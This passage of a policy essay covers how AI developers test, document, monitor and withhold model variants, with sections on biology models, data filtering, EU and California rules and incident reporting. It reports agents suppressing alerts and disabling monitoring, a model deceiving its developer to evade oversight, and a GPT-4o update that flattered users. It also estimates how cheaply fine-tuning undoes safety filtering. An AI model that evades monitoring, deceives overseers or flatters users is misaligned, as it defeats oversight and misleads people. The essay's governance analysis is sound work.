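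Outside reaction was fairly favourable. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised the company for fine-tuning the model and for disclosing which recommendations it had rejected. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but thought releasing it made the world safer on balance. A 25% chance of misjudging the threshold is large for a decision nobody can reverse, although a model can reach High without anyone using it to cause severe harm.

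Mowshowitz approved of testing the altered model against both an absolute threshold and existing open models. He still thought the release was a huge mistake, mainly because rivals could learn from gpt-oss's visible reasoning and train their own models on its output. A review limited to what attackers could do with the weights would miss this risk, since the harm might come from a more capable successor that another company builds.

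### What other open-weight developers disclose

Other developers have published little that answers the same questions. Mowshowitz wrote in August 2025 that Meta and DeepSeek don't stop to ask about malicious fine-tuning "in any way visible to us" when they publish a model. No Chinese developer appears to have published a study comparable to OpenAI's in 2025 or 2026. Some may have run such tests privately, but people outside the companies can't rely on tests they haven't seen.

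As a result, some of the public evidence about the dangers of Chinese open models comes from OpenAI, which tested them to justify its own release. Wallace and colleagues admit that they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival. A developer that wants to argue that its model adds little to what is already available should fine-tune at least the strongest rival, so that it doesn't compare its own model's worst-case performance with the rival's ordinary performance.

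### Biology models and small teams

Many specialist biology models learn from gene or protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers usually publish the weights. Some are university groups with no safety department, so the people who built the model often also judge its risks.

Evo 2, a genetic model associated with the non-profit Arc Institute, is the best-known example of a simple precaution, which is to leave risky data out of training. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, reports that this weakened Evo 2's performance on human viruses.

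Excluding data suits a small team because the team does the work once, before training, and needs no staff to monitor users afterwards. But it makes the model less useful to scientists who study the excluded viruses to develop vaccines or treatments. Other developers have made different choices.

| Model | Decision |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | The web server doesn't make predictions for certain viral proteins |
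| Evo 2 | Leave out viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| ESM3-open | Leave out a large set of viral proteins |
| Protein Set Transformer | Keep viral data, because few of the viruses infect people |
| LV-3C and LV-5B | Keep human pathogens, because the models aren't built to generate new sequences |

*Protein Set Transformer* says that only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans and 1% infect mammals, and that the model wasn't trained with information about which hosts the viruses infect. Both are sensible things to check, but a small share of the data can still teach a model something useful about human viruses. The share alone also doesn't show what someone could do with the model after fine-tuning it.

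*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* relies on the design of the models it describes, LV-3C and LV-5B, to limit risk. They predict individual missing positions instead of writing whole sequences, so they are less useful for designing new viruses than a model like Evo. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a model trained this way can still rank mutations by their likely effects, which might help an attacker choose between designs made by other means.

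### Whether leaving out data works

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested Evo 2's data exclusion by fine-tuning the model on viral sequences. In two case studies, less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end H100 chip enabled the model to handle a virus it hadn't seen about as well as harmless DNA from its original training, provided that the new data included close relatives of the virus. With more distant relatives, the model improved only a little in one case and not significantly in the other. Broad exclusions may therefore be harder to undo than narrow ones, although an attacker who has data on the target virus could fine-tune on that instead of on its relatives.

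Fine-tuning also made Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses match laboratory results more closely. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking, its average score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours on an H100. That is still a weak correlation, but it is much closer to the score of a model whose training data included the viruses that Evo 2's developers had left out. More worryingly, a simple statistical tool applied to Evo 2's internal activity before fine-tuning did about as well as that other model, so Evo 2 already contained some of the relevant information.

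Nobody outside Evo 2's team can know how well it would have performed had it been trained on the excluded data, because there is no otherwise identical model to compare it with. Researchers from Oxford, AISI, SecureBio and elsewhere avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) by training protein models of five sizes both with and without viral proteins. They then fine-tuned filtered models on the missing proteins and measured how much computing it took to restore the lost ability.

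The exclusion worked at first, and it worked better on larger models. In the largest, with 3 billion parameters, the average correlation for predicting the effects of viral mutations fell by 0.124, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. But most of that loss came from one family of viruses, and the exclusion made almost no difference on some others. Leaving out a group of viruses may therefore not protect equally against misuse of each of them.

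Fine-tuning then restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing cost was between $47 and $79. The cost did rise faster than the model's size. Between the 150-million-parameter model and the 3-billion one, a twentyfold increase in size raised it by a factor of somewhere between 32 and 83. If that trend continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000, which is affordable for a small company. (The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, so the true cost could be quite different.)

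Data exclusion lasts longer in chatbots than refusal training does, but it may not be expensive to undo there either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that its filtered language models withstood more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in a model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker has suitable data and knows how to use it. For some attackers, those two requirements may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

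The low cost also means that a small team can afford a worst-case test. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100, the 29-hour run on Evo 2 would cost about $116. Paying for the test is easier than handling the more dangerous copy of the model it creates, which the team has to store securely and then delete. A university group would probably do better to ask AISI, SecureBio or a similar organisation to run the test before publication, and to agree beforehand which result would stop the group from publishing.

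### Managed access

A team that can't rely on excluding data can instead control who uses the complete model, which is called managed access. The simplest form is a web server like AlphaFold 3's, where scientists submit a protein and receive a prediction, so the operator can refuse certain requests and later change which ones it refuses. This protection works only as long as people can't get an unrestricted copy of the model elsewhere.

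*The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes governing the "embargo window", the period before a new biology model spreads. Testers during that window would have to consider both what the model can already do and what it might gain from more biological data. Some of that data may be in company or government collections that outside reviewers can't examine, so they would need to allow a safety margin for capabilities it might add.

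Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could produce two versions of the same model. The developer trains the model so that knowledge with dangerous uses collects in a small part of its parameters, then removes that part before publication. Trusted users could get the complete version, and everyone else the reduced one. This seems better for vaccine research than leaving data with dangerous uses out of training. The developer would still have to check that fine-tuning doesn't easily restore the removed knowledge.

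All of these options need someone to decide who counts as a trusted user, and a server also costs money to run. A university group may lose its funding or its only engineer a year after publishing a paper. A national research institute could host the models of many such groups and apply one set of identity checks. It should keep the weights on its own servers if possible, because any vetted scientist who receives a copy could leak it, and one leak has the same effect as publication.

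### When somebody else uploads a dangerous variant

After publication, most variants come from people the developer has never met. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) mapped 17,104 language models on Hugging Face and classified 11,598 of them as uncensored. The mapping started from known uncensored models, so the proportion across the whole site can't be inferred from these figures. Most of these variants may be fairly harmless, since removing a small model's refusals doesn't give it the knowledge to make a weapon. But with so many variants, it is unlikely that anybody gives each one a release review.

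Hugging Face can remove uploads and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* explains that users must reduce the risk of misuse before uploading content that could help produce child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. The prohibited categories that ConductAtlas quotes include terrorist content, harassment and breaches of privacy, but not a model's ability to help with biological or cyber attacks. Hugging Face can also act against other models case by case, but the clause that allows this doesn't define criteria, process or notice requirements. Hugging Face could take down a dangerous biology model, but a developer who reported one couldn't predict from the policy whether it would, or how quickly.

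Removing a model from one site may not achieve much. When Civitai, a site for image-generation models, banned models that imitate real people, its users organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of people joined a channel where members found removed models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and that some shared software for batch uploads. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later reported that the material was easy to find with a public search tool.

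Those models made sexual images, and a site might respond much faster to one that helps people make weapons, but the copying would work the same way. Before publishing, a developer should at least arrange an emergency contact at each major site and ask the sites to alert one another about dangerous variants. Quick removal is worth doing because it can limit the number of copies, even if it can't eliminate them. Civitai had announced that it would give uploaders a short time before deleting their models, which would be unwise for a dangerous biology model.

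### Publishing despite a worrying result

Supporters of publication can point to benefits that a hosted service can't fully provide. Altman has argued that people should be able to control and modify their own AI, and that open models enable new research. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, and OpenAI expects open models to be especially useful for health care in places where cost and privacy are obstacles. Publication also helps safety researchers. Wei and colleagues could examine Evo 2's internal activity only because they had its weights.

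Those are good reasons to publish many models, but they don't usually require the ability that caused the concern. A hospital that summarises patient records doesn't need help with virology experiments. Safety researchers do need access to dangerous models, but a developer can give a few dozen researchers supervised access without publishing the weights.

Defence is a stronger argument for publication, because defenders may need the same knowledge that an attacker would misuse. A small security team might use a published model to find flaws in software that it can't send to an outside company, and a vaccine researcher might need a biology model that understands human viruses. But publication removes the head start that a restricted release gives defenders, so the argument is stronger for security teams that can repair flaws quickly than for vaccine researchers.

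The argument that similar models are already available depends on how similar they are. David Manheim, a critic of publishing the most capable models, thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to an attacker than models people could already use without monitoring. Mowshowitz accepts that matching an existing danger doesn't make things much worse, but adds that gpt-oss was smaller and cheaper to run than its rivals, and that the next developer can use it as the new standard. Small gains could then compound, and ten successive releases that each gained 5% would together gain 63%.

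Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and recommend also considering absolute risk. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High threshold. OpenAI will find it hard to publish such a model under its own rules unless researchers find safeguards that withstand fine-tuning or the company uses its framework's clause on rivals' releases.

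## Writing down the decision

A release decision often stays in effect after people have forgotten the reasons for it. If somebody finds a new jailbreak six months after a launch, the developer has to work out which version the reviewers tested, what kind of attacker they had in mind and how well the safeguards performed. Without a written record, nobody can tell whether the jailbreak contradicts the reviewers' reasoning or whether they had already allowed for it. Developers write the fullest account for themselves, send some of it to regulators and publish even less of it.

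### From test results to system card

OpenAI starts with a Capabilities Report, which contains the automated test results and anything that should affect how people interpret them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI decides in advance which score on each test would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. If no score is that high, the Safety Advisory Group can clear the model without asking for slower work such as expert red-teaming. A tester who got a dangerous answer in an ordinary conversation should make sure the report mentions it, because the test scores may not have changed.

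If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways somebody could cause severe harm with the model and matches each one to security controls and other safeguards. For each safeguard, OpenAI decides how to measure how well it works and what result is good enough. In the home-repair example, the report might list a customer borrowing an electrician's password. The safeguard would be a code sent to the electrician's phone, and it would pass if no more than one of 50 testers got past it. The report also covers the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence.

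OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, but it abandoned that approach in 2025 as flawed. A low score with refusals in place mostly shows that the refusals work on those particular questions. For example, gpt-oss later scored zero by refusing to answer.

OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, so it often relies on an existing Safeguards Report. This saves a lot of work, but somebody has to check that the old report still applies, especially if it relied on the model refusing requests that the variant no longer refuses.

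OpenAI also promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. In the framework, it does not promise to document the chief executive's reasons for rejecting the group's advice, although it does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases. Its May 2026 governance framework partly fills this gap. Under it, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Those conditions are probably the most useful part for a later reader, who can test a claim like "this holds as long as testers need more than 40 hours to find a jailbreak" more easily than "the classifiers are good enough."

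Anthropic introduced a similar pair of reports in October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own pair parallels them. In a Capability Report, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough below the thresholds, which is harder than listing its scores on preset tests. It also kept a public page with overviews of past reports.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has written Risk Reports that each cover all its public models and some internal ones. In each report, Anthropic describes the threats it considered, the test evidence and the safeguards. It assesses the risk that remains from each threat and explains whether the benefits justify the overall risk. It also reviews its past decisions. If it began using a significant new model internally between two reports, it has to explain how it decided to do so and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The chief executive and the Responsible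 Scaling Officer approve the report, and Anthropic publishes a redacted version.

A Risk Report gives a better view of the company's overall risk than separate model reports do, but it can be a poor record of one variant. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group, and it doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. Suppose it publishes one on July 1 that covers its models as of June 1, the earliest cutoff the policy allows. A variant released on June 2 doesn't have to appear until the next report, which may come out as late as January 1, seven months after the launch.

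Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model, and can include it in the system card. For any other variant, the system card is likely to be the only public account for several months.

Google DeepMind's main document is the safety case, which starts with one claim, such as "releasing this variant won't make it significantly easier for a beginner to make a known biological weapon". The developer then divides it into smaller claims, for example, that attackers can't get useful answers through the product and that they can't get hold of the model any other way. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can accept one and reject another. If the developer has changed only the system prompt, reviewers can concentrate on the claim about the product. Google DeepMind's governance body approves the case, while outsiders mostly depend on what the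 company publishes with the model.

OpenAI is moving towards safety cases too. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities add complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of the aviation or nuclear industries. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

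Because OpenAI reviews a model before each new stage, whoever records an approval has to state which stage it covers. In the research stage, the company relies heavily on sandboxes and keeps training runs off the internet. These protections matter much less once a customer runs the model as an agent on their own computer, so a manager can't justify a public release by copying the argument for research use.

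The last document is the system card, which is where most outsiders start. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category it tracks, its reasoning for the release and any other decisive information. If the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. The list doesn't include who made the decision or whether anyone objected, so readers may not learn, for example, that two of the company's biologists disagreed with its conclusion.

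### Legal duties for a changed model

A developer's policy and the law may define a dangerous model differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a fixed number of deaths. It has separate compliance documents for laws that set numbers. OpenAI has one framework for its own standards and another for its legal duties. Reviewers may therefore have to reach and record two conclusions about the same model variant.

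The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Under its safety and security chapter, they send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public gets at most a summary. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, includes any outside evaluations, and explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that explanation would fail. OpenAI's similar wording comes from this requirement.

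OpenAI Ireland Limited holds OpenAI's legal responsibility in Europe, and its directors oversee systemic risk there. OpenAI's own framework gives a different board the power to reverse a launch, so a complete file should show that both boards had the same information.

The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a retrained variant usually needs an updated Model Report instead of a new one. OpenAI explains that it must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. If the developer made the change deliberately, the Code requires it to finish the new assessment and the update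 before offering the changed model in the EU. A variant with newly dangerous answers would clearly fall under this rule.

Under the guidelines, however, an outside company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing refusals or restoring filtered knowledge usually takes far less, so people who upload altered models to Hugging Face probably don't owe the AI Office a report.

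Developers also have to update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't materially changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model the developer has already assessed. To qualify for the last exception, a model must create no materially different route to harm and score at most negligibly higher than the older model on relevant quick tests. It must also have no known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

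That last condition makes the EU exception stricter than OpenAI's capability-based exemption for minor variants. A variant that differs only in refusing fewer requests could qualify for OpenAI's exemption, but it shouldn't count as similarly safe under the Code.

OpenAI may also run a smaller set of tests when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the Model Report needs changing, but it doesn't commit to doing this every time. A smaller developer that has never written such a report could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of an imaginary developer. The draft draws mainly on the Code and has sections on the contents of model reports and on updates.

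California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. According to the training company Enterprise DNA (2026), the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

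The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", so it's safer to judge a modification by its effect on the model than by the size of the training run. If a developer's own reviewers wrote that a fine-tune quadrupled the rate of dangerous answers, it would be hard to argue in court that the change was minor because it used a thousandth of the original computing power.

SB 53's compute threshold leaves another gap, because a small distilled model might fall below 10²⁶ operations even if it learned dangerous skills from a much larger one. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its governance framework, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Reviewers should not skip the review just because SB 53 doesn't apply.

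SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A dangerous answer in a controlled test isn't normally a critical safety incident. One of the law's examples is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent misbehaves while staff are using it, the company could therefore face a legal reporting deadline before it has made any decision about release.

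Developers that follow the EU Code have 2 days to send a first report of a serious incident if it involves serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm such as an injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Because of these deadlines, a regulator will probably ask exactly when somebody recognised the problem, so the first log entry should record that time.

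Illinois's approach adds audits. An auditor who arrives months after a launch can't observe the review, so the quality of the audit depends on what people wrote down at the time. Anthropic already commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its policy's main procedures. That check doesn't cover the outcomes of its decisions, so a company could pass it by producing every required document on time and still release a model it should have withheld.

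### A one-page decision record

Long reports are useful to specialists, but someone reopening a decision first needs a page that explains it. This invented record continues the earlier example, in which testers flagged 4 answers from the predecessor (R-3.0) and 18 from the variant (R-3.1) in 400 new runs of each model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | R-3.1, build 412. Fine-tuned from R-3.0 on customer-service conversations. System prompt 17, classifier set 9, no tools. Read-only copy stored |
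| Finding | Accurate answers to some dangerous biology questions that R-3.0 usually refuses. Text in restricted store, case 118 |
| Comparison | Classifiers off: 18 of 400 answers flagged, against 4 of 400 for R-3.0 (p ≈ 0.004). Copies without refusals did equally well, so knowledge appears unchanged. Replaying the flagged answers, classifiers blocked 17 of 18, and 4 of 4 for R-3.0 |
| Test limits | One subject, English only, single questions only. Two graders, who disagreed on three answers. No outside tester |
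| Options considered | Release now. Release to vetted customers (rejected: no vetting system exists). Withhold and repair (about nine days) |
| Dissent | Product lead: release now, because classifiers stop nearly everything and customers need the faster model. Biology lead: also suspend R-3.0 until the classifiers improve |
| Decision | Withhold R-3.1. Restore refusals and submit the result as R-3.2. Keep R-3.0 in service with stricter classifiers |
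| Conditions | R-3.2 may launch if graders flag no more than 3 of 7,750 answers with all safeguards on |
| Decider | Chief executive, by name |
| Date | October 14, 2026, 16:20 |
| Review trigger | Any confirmed dangerous biology answer from R-3.0, any change to its classifiers or system prompt, or November 14 at the latest |

The record should also name the version of the company's policy that applied. Policies can change quickly, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) illustrates, and a later reader could otherwise blame the reviewers for missing a step that was added later.

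The comparison has to include the safeguards because customers would use the whole product. One dangerous answer got through in 400 runs of R-3.1, a rate of 0.25%. If that estimate is right, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 22% chance of getting at least one such answer. That risk is the best reply to the product lead, who is right that the classifiers blocked nearly everything. The biology lead's objection is harder to answer. The classifiers blocked all four flagged answers from R-3.0, but four is too few to give much evidence that they would catch the next one.

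Both objections belong in the record even though neither succeeded. If a customer later gets a dangerous answer from R-3.0, the company will know that somebody warned it and what evidence it had at the time. Staff are more likely to raise objections if they know their objections will be recorded. They may prefer to be identified by role instead of by name, which is usually enough for a later reader.

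The reason for rejecting each option also belongs in the record, because it may later stop applying. The only reason this company ruled out a release to vetted customers was that it had no way to vet them. Once it can, the next review should reconsider that option. If the record listed it only as "not suitable", reviewers would have no reason to do so.

The company wants the launch condition to give 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is below 0.1%. The simplest condition is no flagged answers in 3,000 runs, but a good model would often fail it. If R-3.2's true rate is 0.03%, well within the limit, its chance of producing no flagged answers is (1 − 0.0003)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 41%. With 7,750 runs, the company can allow up to three flagged answers with the same confidence, and the good model would pass about 79% of the time.

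| Condition | Rate it rules out | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.03% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 flagged in 3,000 runs | Above 0.1% | 41% |
| Up to 3 flagged in 7,750 runs | Above 0.1% | 79% |

The larger test costs more, but a good model is less likely to fail it than a smaller test, so the team is less likely to ask for a rerun. The company should write down in advance whether the team may try again if R-3.2 fails, and with what changes.

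A large company could attach this page to its longer reports. For a university group with a new biology model, the page and the test data might be the entire file. Such a group has fewer people to consult, so it's especially important to record who outside the team read the evidence.

### Removing hazardous detail

The invented record contains almost nothing that would help an attacker, because it refers to the dangerous text by a case number. Most of it could go into a system card unchanged. The company would still want to remove the classifier results, at least while R-3.0 is in service, since they show that about one flagged answer in 18 got past the classifiers. It should also leave out anything that identifies which requests succeeded. After repairing the weakness, the company could publish more, as software companies often do with security flaws they have fixed.

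Outsiders can use the numbers that remain to check the main argument. Writing "18 of 400, against 4 of 400" shows how strong the comparison was without disclosing any biology. Writing "The variant showed somewhat elevated rates in some areas" is no safer and far less informative. Readers should ask a company that replaces figures with vague descriptions what danger the figures posed.

Anthropic's reasons for redacting a Risk Report include public safety, legal duties, intellectual property and privacy. It discloses every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly. The justifications are useful because a reader may not otherwise be able to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a dangerous instruction. Readers may reasonably accept a redaction that protects the public but be less willing to accept one that protects a training method, especially if the safety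 argument depends on that method.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes, and it doesn't promise to mark where it has done so. Summaries can be harder to judge than visible redactions, because a summary may leave out a bad result on one test out of nine without showing that anything is missing. California's SB 53 is stricter about the documents it requires. Developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

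Outside reviewers can check redactions on the public's behalf. In a full review of a Risk Report, Anthropic asks them whether they agree with its reasons for the redactions and whether any missing material bears on their disagreements with the report. They can't publish the confidential details, but they are free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review. A reviewer could write that the company's conclusion about biology depends heavily on evidence the public can't see, and that the evidence is weak. For a single variant, a developer could ask one outside biologist to read the restricted file and publish a similar assessment in two or three sentences.

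Companies also have a legal reason to say less. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's legal violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

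Both statements could be true, since a company can publish a great deal and still leave out what matters most. But Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Other companies may conclude that honest reports will be used against them in court. That would be a bad lesson, and courts and regulators could discourage it by counting prompt disclosure in a company's favour.

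### Models that never come out

The public knows less about models that developers withhold, because these usually don't get a system card. OpenAI explained its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in remarks to the press and later mentioned the model briefly in its November post on managing risk. It doesn't seem to have published a system card for the model, so outsiders can't compare its test results with those of the models that came before and after it.

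The law does little to fill this gap. California requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to others, and the EU requires a Model Report when the developer puts the model on the market. A model that stays inside the company needs neither. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but these aren't public. If a company withholds a variant and stops using it internally, the company may never have to tell anyone what it found.

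Released models are harder to judge without records of the ones that were held back. Suppose a dangerous variant has a 10% chance of passing a company's tests by luck. If the company retrains without fixing the problem and tests seven variants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, assuming the results are independent. The system card for a variant that passed would report the pass and might leave out the failures. Any card for a replacement model should therefore state how many earlier candidates failed the same tests and what the developer changed between them.

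Embedded evaluators may provide some of the missing information. According to ITPro, OpenAI is giving Apollo Research access to selected unreleased models and records of changes during training. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewarded and one on testing, internal use and whether anyone would notice misbehaviour. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each report will also list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. The reports could describe a model that OpenAI never releases, but Apollo's assignment wouldn't cover a variant withheld because it gave dangerous answers about biology.

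A developer could publish a short notice whenever it withholds a variant after a formal release review. The notice would identify the predecessor, the general type of problem, the test results that led to the decision and what the developer intends to do next. It wouldn't need to cover the experimental copies that developers discard during ordinary training, since nobody had proposed to release them.

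There are reasonable objections to publishing these decisions. A notice that a new model is unusually good at biology might attract thieves while the weights still exist, and rivals could learn from it that a certain training method works. The developer could deal with the risk of theft by waiting to publish until it has secured or deleted the weights. Helping rivals is harder to avoid, but a few lines about failed tests would reveal much less than a typical system card. A bigger problem is that a company gains little from publishing its failures when its rivals don't publish theirs, so the practice may spread only if a regulator requires it.

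## Monitoring after the decision and reopening the review

Under the invented decision record for R-3.0, any confirmed dangerous biology answer reopens the review. For that to work, the company has to notice the answer among millions of ordinary conversations, judge whether it is serious enough to act on, and be able to withdraw the model from users.

### What a conditional release needs

Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will raise 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, far more than specialists can read. If a slower, more accurate model checks everything flagged and keeps 90% of the real alarms but only 1% of the false ones,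 the specialists get about 108 conversations a day, 8 of them dangerous. They can read that many, but the two steps together miss about two of the 10 dangerous conversations.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, because each request looks harmless by itself. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed offline monitoring and threat intelligence alongside its live classifiers. Analyzing patterns across conversations requires storing them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required Claude Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, investigators who learn of a jailbreak on day 45 can't see who used it in the first two weeks.

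Monitoring should also cover models that are no longer the newest. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) described misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and all the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company also tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack, and no test before launch can provide this evidence.

A trigger for reopening the review has to be specific enough that whoever is on duty on a Sunday can tell whether it has happened. For jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four scores:

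- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily other people can get hold of it.

Anthropic is drafting the jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A review has to reopen long before that. It would be safer to reopen it whenever a jailbreak's capability gain is high, even if the jailbreak is obscure, because it can become easy to find overnight if somebody posts the technique online.

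The company also needs to practise withdrawing the model before it has to do so. It can keep the predecessor ready to run and rehearse switching back to it on a small share of traffic, including traffic through cloud partners. The rehearsal should include withdrawing the model from one country, one group of customers or one feature. If the company can only switch the model off for everyone, it will sometimes withdraw it more widely than necessary and sometimes wait too long to act.

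When the condition for reopening the review is met, the person on duty decides whether the model stays available during the review and records the time, because a legal deadline for reporting the incident may already have started. Testers then compare the exact version customers have with its predecessor again. If the fault is in the safeguards, the company may also have to hold back later models, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

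### Keeping a model that won't come out

When a company withholds a variant, the weights, the saved snapshots, and the copies that testers modified to remove refusals still exist. Deleting everything would prevent anyone from reinvestigating the cause or comparing a later model with the old one, so it seems better to keep one sealed copy that two people must open together, with a log of every use. Any copy without refusals needs at least as much protection, because it would be more useful to a thief than the variant itself.

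Staff may want to keep using the model. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company had no plans to release it but used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so this may not be a case of withholding a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it possible that Model 2 is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too likely to speed up rivals.

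Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company can therefore rely heavily on a model it has tested less than the ones it sells. If it withheld a variant because of a dangerous ability, only a few named people should have access by default, for stated purposes such as repairing the variant or building better classifiers.

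A withheld model's faults can easily return if the company trains a successor on data the model generated, because the successor may learn the dangerous material too. Filtering that data helps, but filters can fail. The Next Web reports that one of Anthropic's mechanisms for excluding data from training failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations leaked into training data. It makes sense to label each dataset with the model that generated it, and to test every successor for the fault that led the company to withhold the earlier model.

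### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A review could go wrong in the same way over a dangerous answer, although this behaviour did not involve help with weapons.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of test users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and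 style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The users' approval was weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the update to earn thumbs-up ratings, and its user trial included those ratings among its measures. Approval would be just as misleading for a dangerous answer, since someone planning an attack would also approve of it. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't depend on whether the answers pleased users.

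People at OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. But the launch process included no test for sycophancy, so the model's good scores were no evidence against it.

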